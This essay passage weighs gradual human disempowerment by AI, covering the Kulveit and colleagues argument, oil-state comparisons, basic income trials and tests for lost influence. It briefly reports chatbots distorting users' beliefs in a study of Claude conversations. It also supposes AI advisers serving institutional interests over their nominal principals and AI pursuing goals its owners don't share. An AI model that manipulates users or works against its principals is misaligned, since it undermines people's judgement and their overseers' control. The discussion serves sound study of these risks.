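The sample was not random. The university invited more than 4,000 experts and fewer than one in ten replied, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. The percentages are therefore not a reliable estimate of what experts in general believe.

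Many of the essayists predicted that people would passively accept AI's influence and so feel no need for resilience. Passive acceptance is much easier to imagine for AI than for augmentation, because someone can start following an AI's recommendations without ever deciding to, but has to choose to get a brain implant. If the essayists are right, passive acceptance would tend to make people dependent on AI rather than lead them to augment themselves to match it.

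One respondent, Avi Bar-Zeev, expected society to split into people who build their lives around AI, people who resist it like "the modern Amish", and pragmatists who adopt it late. He worried that these groups could become like castes. The Swiss survey roughly indicates how large the groups might be, at least for implants and wearables. In 2025 it classed 14 per cent of people as convinced, 44 per cent as considering the technologies and 43 per cent as sceptical. The convinced and sceptical groups had both grown slightly since 2023, though the change could be due to chance.

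In the university's 2025 study, about 300 experts predicted what being human would be like in 2035. About six in ten expected AI to change people deeply or fundamentally by then. Half expected the changes to be equally good and bad, 23 per cent expected them to be mostly bad, and 16 per cent expected them to be mostly good. The study was about how using AI would affect traits such as empathy and deep thinking, so it is not a forecast of implants or gene editing.

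Forecasts for augmentation usually give dates for inventions, not for when ordinary people will use them. Schons's optimistic estimate for the first human brain emulation is the late 2040s, but that would be in a laboratory, and wider use would come later. Phoenix expects people to get brain chips in the "not-so-distant future". In the interview *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)*, Hodak, who runs the implant company Science Corporation, predicted that 2035 would be a very different world from 2025. But better treatments for blindness and paralysis could make that true for patients without changing anything for healthy people.

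Both men could be right about the long run, but implants could still arrive too late for anyone hoping to keep up with AI. A company would first have to finish trials in patients, then show that an implant improves a healthy person's thinking, and then persuade people to have the operation. If AI overtakes people around 2030, the fifth of Americans who said they would want a chip are unlikely to have been able to buy one by then.

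## What happens to people with neither augmentation nor a role?

If implants arrive too late and AI does almost all useful work, most people will have to live on what they own or what others give them. They might live very well. But governments and companies treat people fairly well today partly because they need them, and could stop when the need disappears.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version of this argument. It argues that people could lose control of their future through a long series of decisions that each look sensible, without any AI system seizing power.

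### How could people lose influence gradually?

The argument has six steps:

1. **Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well.** Companies make things people want, and most rich states protect their citizens.
2. **They do so for two reasons.** People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. Economies, states and cultures also run on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly.
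3. **AI removes the need for people.** A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't. People without wages then have less to spend, and they can't threaten to strike.
4. **AI also makes harmful incentives more powerful.** A media company already earns money by keeping people scrolling when they would rather sleep, and AI could make it much better at this.
5. **Trouble in one area spreads to others.** A company that grows rich from AI can lobby for laws that suit it, and pay for media that make those laws popular.
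6. **People eventually can't command resources or change course.** In the worst case they can't even secure food.

Culture is the least obvious part of the argument. In the past, a society whose ideas left people too ill or distracted to work would have become poor, which limited how harmful its ideas could get. Tom Davidson accepts this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, though he is sceptical of much of the argument. Once AI does the work, an economy could thrive even if its culture made people miserable.

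There is some evidence that chatbots can lead people away from their own judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for cases where the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but with hundreds of millions of users, even that low rate could affect many people. The paper also describes how the problem could spread through the economy. Teams of people and AI could drive out all-human teams if their work costs less, even if it fits human values less well.

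### What if a state stopped needing its citizens?

Suppose a government spends $150,000 on educating a child, who grows up to pay $400,000 in tax. The government gains $250,000, so it has a financial reason to fund schools even if it doesn't care about children. If AI does the work and there are no wages to tax, the government loses the $150,000 instead. Voters might still insist on funding schools, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to do so.

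Soldiers matter for a similar reason. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Armed drones would carry out such an order unless someone had designed them not to.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration". He thinks it emerged because countries needed educated, free citizens to compete with their rivals. That need explains some of the history, but people also won rights by protesting and by persuading others that they deserved them.

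Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a state that depends on AI revenue with one that depends on oil. Resource-rich countries tend to do badly, which economists call the resource curse. When a state's revenue comes from natural resources, its rulers gain little from healthy, educated citizens. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether that share rises towards the share that oil supplies in petrostates (about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia).

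But oil states have treated their people very differently:

| Country | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | Child deaths fell slowly, from 263 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 109 in 2010 | A small group around the president kept the money |
| Oman | Child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births to 9 over roughly the same period | The sultan feared revolt and spent heavily on public services |
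| Norway | The state built up a fund worth over $300,000 per person | It was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil |

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, exaggerates in claiming that most people in oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty. Equatorial Guinea and Oman had similar oil income per person but different outcomes, so oil wealth doesn't automatically leave most people poor.

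The successes are only partly reassuring. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain Oman by their finding that autocrats tend to share the money when they fear an uprising. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and drones to remove that fear. Norway's example is more hopeful, because it suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it. AI also differs from oil in two ways that have opposite effects. It won't run out, so a state has less reason to maintain other industries. But an AI company has to keep competing with newer systems, so its profits may be less dependable than income from an oil field.

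### Why might people keep their influence anyway?

**AI might do what its owners want.** Davidson thinks the argument is convincing only if AI pursues goals its owners don't share, or a small group of people seizes power. If AI is obedient, a shareholder could ask her AI adviser whether a company's plans will hurt her in 20 years, and vote against them if so. Davidson also questions why economies, states and cultures would make one another worse. They work fairly well now, so they might just as easily help one another keep working well.

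This is a strong objection to the idea that everyone will lose power to machines, but it is much less comforting to someone who owns no AI. If a few hundred people control everything through obedient AI, the other eight billion have still lost their influence.

Defenders of the argument also doubt that even the owners of obedient AI would stay in charge. An AI adviser to a government department might serve the department's interests rather than those of the minister who nominally runs it. Similarly, British taxes still go to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends them. Critics reply that kings lost their power through war and the threat of execution, so the example hardly shows that power slips away unnoticed.

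Competition is a better reason for doubt. Companies could face the same dilemma Ana and Ben faced over implants. Each might hand decisions to obedient AI because its rivals had, even if all the owners preferred to go more slowly. AI might help the owners negotiate an agreement, but they would still have to trust one another to keep it.

**People would still have votes and property.** A retired person can live comfortably on savings and shares without being useful to anyone. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a largely sympathetic review, questions whether the link between paying tax and having a say is crucial. People who pay no income tax can vote in modern democracies, which supports that doubt. Rich people would also have a reason to defend small investors' property, because a government that seized it could seize theirs too.

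Critics respond by asking who would enforce these rights. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could replace lost wages, but they point out that it makes people more dependent on the state as the state becomes less dependent on them. People who lose their savings today can usually go back to work, a fallback that people living entirely on a pension don't have. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could at least vote him out, and the dividend has continued.

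A government that protects some people's property may not protect everyone's. In the nineteenth century, the United States took most Native American land while firmly protecting settlers' property.

**Pensioners and children already live without working.** Rich countries spend about 8 per cent of GDP on public pensions, on average. People support their parents out of love and a sense of fairness, and AI wouldn't abolish either motive. But pensioners and children are also protected because most voters expect to grow old and governments need today's children as tomorrow's workers. The example shows that people who hold power will often provide for others who don't work, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if only a small group held power.

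The philosopher Adam Bales raises a more basic doubt in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for saying too little about the social processes they depend on. The criticism is fair, since a convincing account would have to explain, for example, why voters whose incomes were falling didn't elect someone who promised to tax AI companies. One possible answer is that the candidate's country would fear losing the AI race, but nobody has worked this out in much detail.

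Estimates of the danger vary. Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) treats AI that concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would have very bad consequences. No society has ever managed without human labour, so there is no data to support either assessment.

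### What would the good version look like?

Carvalho also thinks AI might create great abundance and more freedom than people have ever had. In that future, people could live on income from **ownership** of shares, land or a stake in a public fund, on **transfers** from a government, or on both. Transfers include pensions and basic income, which gives everyone regular money without conditions.

To live on investment returns, people would need to own far more than Norway's fund holds per person. A 3 per cent return on the fund's $300,000 per person is $9,000 a year, which is a helpful supplement in a rich country but not enough to live on. An income of $30,000 at the same rate would require $1 million per person. That is far more than most people own today, but it might be within reach if AI made the economy ten times larger.

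Broad ownership would have to come early, because people who have already lost their jobs will have little money to buy shares in AI companies. In 2025 most Americans could not legally invest directly in OpenAI or Anthropic, because both were private companies. Transfers can reach people who own nothing, but a government can change them every year. A stake in a fund with strong legal protection would be harder to take away, though it would still depend on the courts.

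People with neither augmentation nor a role need not be disempowered. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective ability to set and reset the goals that shape its future. A country's citizens would still be in control if they did no work at all but could vote to close an AI-run industry and have that vote take effect.

### Would people be happy without work?

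Losing a job makes most people unhappy. When the psychologists Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined hundreds of studies in 2009, they found psychological problems in 34 per cent of unemployed people and 16 per cent of those with jobs. Some people lose their jobs because they are already unwell, but studies that follow people over time show that unemployment itself harms mental health.

Losing a job takes away more than income. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where almost everyone depended on one factory. After it closed, people had far more free time, yet they borrowed about half as many books from the library, even though borrowing had become free. Jahoda concluded that a job also gives people a timetable, company, status and a shared purpose.

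Retirement, by contrast, does most people little harm. The psychologist Mo Wang found that the wellbeing of about 70 per cent of American retirees hardly changed, while about a quarter felt worse at first and then recovered. Retirees usually have secure incomes, and few people think less of them for not working.

This difference in status seems to matter a lot. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, even though they had no job before or after. If AI took over most work, not having a job might carry no more shame than being retired does now.

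The strongest evidence that work itself has value comes from an experiment by Reshmaan Hussam and her colleagues with 745 Rohingya refugees in a camp in Bangladesh. They gave some of the refugees simple paid work, others the same amount of money without work, and a third group only a small fee. Work improved wellbeing much more than money alone did, and two thirds of the workers were willing to carry on for a while without pay. But the refugees had almost nothing else to do, so the result might not apply to someone like a retired teacher with a garden and grandchildren.

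Basic income trials have had modest effects. In 2017 and 2018 Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month whether or not they found work. Those who answered a survey rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in a control group, but fewer than a third of each group responded. In an American trial that Sam Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than people who received $50 a month. Their stress fell in the first year, but this improvement had disappeared by the second.

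These trials are weak evidence about a world without work, because the payments were temporary and most of the recipients' neighbours still had jobs. But they suggest that money alone won't replace what Jahoda thought people get from a job. Clubs, sport, religion and volunteering could provide much of it, as they do for many retired people, but people in Marienthal also had free time and mostly didn't use it that way.

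### Could life have meaning if nothing needed doing?

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case, in which AI has solved every practical problem and people are safe and rich. They no longer need jobs, and many of their hobbies lose their practical purpose too. People have less reason to exercise if a pill keeps them just as fit, or to study if a device can put the knowledge in their heads. Even parents might wonder what to do if a robot could bring up their children better.

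Bostrom identifies several things that would still make life good. People could have great pleasure and rich experiences. They could do things for their own sake, such as listening to music. They could also set themselves goals, as players do when they accept the rules of a game. Carrying a golf ball to the hole, for example, would defeat the point of playing. Other people also give us purposes that no machine can take over, such as visiting a grandmother who wants to see us.

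Some people would find self-imposed goals hollow. A researcher who has spent 20 years looking for a cancer drug wants patients to live, and would get little comfort from redoing the work as a puzzle after AI had found the cure. Her loss is real, but she should still be glad that the patients survive, and it would be strange to wish the disease had lasted longer for her sake.

Bostrom's book is about whether people could flourish in a solved world, and he assumes that the political problems have been solved too. It gives no reason to expect that whoever controls AI would let everyone live in such a world.

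### Do inferior lives matter less?

Chalmers worried that being inferior to AI would drain human lives of significance. One objection is that nearly everyone is already inferior to someone at everything they do. A violinist in a village orchestra knows that thousands of people play better, and a father doesn't love his daughter less because she will never win a Nobel Prize. Chess players still care about their games nearly thirty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

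Chalmers could reply that humanity as a whole would lose something, even if individuals didn't. People would no longer make the great discoveries or decide the direction of civilisation. That would matter to those who take pride in human achievement, but most people have never done much of either, and they don't usually think their lives insignificant as a result.

The worry is stronger when it is about power rather than ability. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could change his mind. Similarly, people who live comfortably at the mercy of AI or its owners could have happy and meaningful lives and still legitimately complain that they are not free. Secure rights would help them, while greater intelligence might not.

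### How could anyone tell the difference from the inside?

A family in a disempowered society might notice very little. Money would still arrive each month, the children would go to school, and there would be an election every four years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could remain numerous and prosperous, and keep their formal authority, after losing their real influence. If people came to accept AI's guidance as passively as many experts expect, they might never ask for anything that would reveal the loss.

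Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major company decisions AI makes, how complex laws become and how far courts rely on AI. These measures would show how much society uses AI, but people can use AI heavily and still control it. A more informative test is what happens when people want something different from what AI systems or their owners want.

| Question | Little major change | Lost influence |
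|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the state? | Workers and many small owners | A few AI companies |
| What happens if a government cuts people's incomes? | It risks losing the next election | It pays no price |
| Can officials explain an important decision? | Yes, and a court can overturn it | They can only repeat what the AI told them |
| What happens when most voters reject a policy that AI companies want? | The policy usually changes | It usually goes ahead |
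| Can people take a job back from AI? | Yes, at a bearable cost | Nobody remembers how to do it |

None of these signs is decisive, partly because ordinary people's influence is already limited. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls with policy outcomes on 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002. After accounting for what the rich and organised interest groups wanted, they found that average citizens' views had almost no effect. Other researchers dispute this, partly because the rich and the middle class agreed on most of the questions. Either way, one bad year would prove little, and researchers would need to measure the trend from before AI took over much of the work.

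The most direct test comes from the last row of the table. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore their influence. A city could check this by asking its staff to run the buses or the benefits office without AI for a week each year. If they managed, people could still take over when needed. If nobody could do the work, the city would learn this while it might still be able to train someone.
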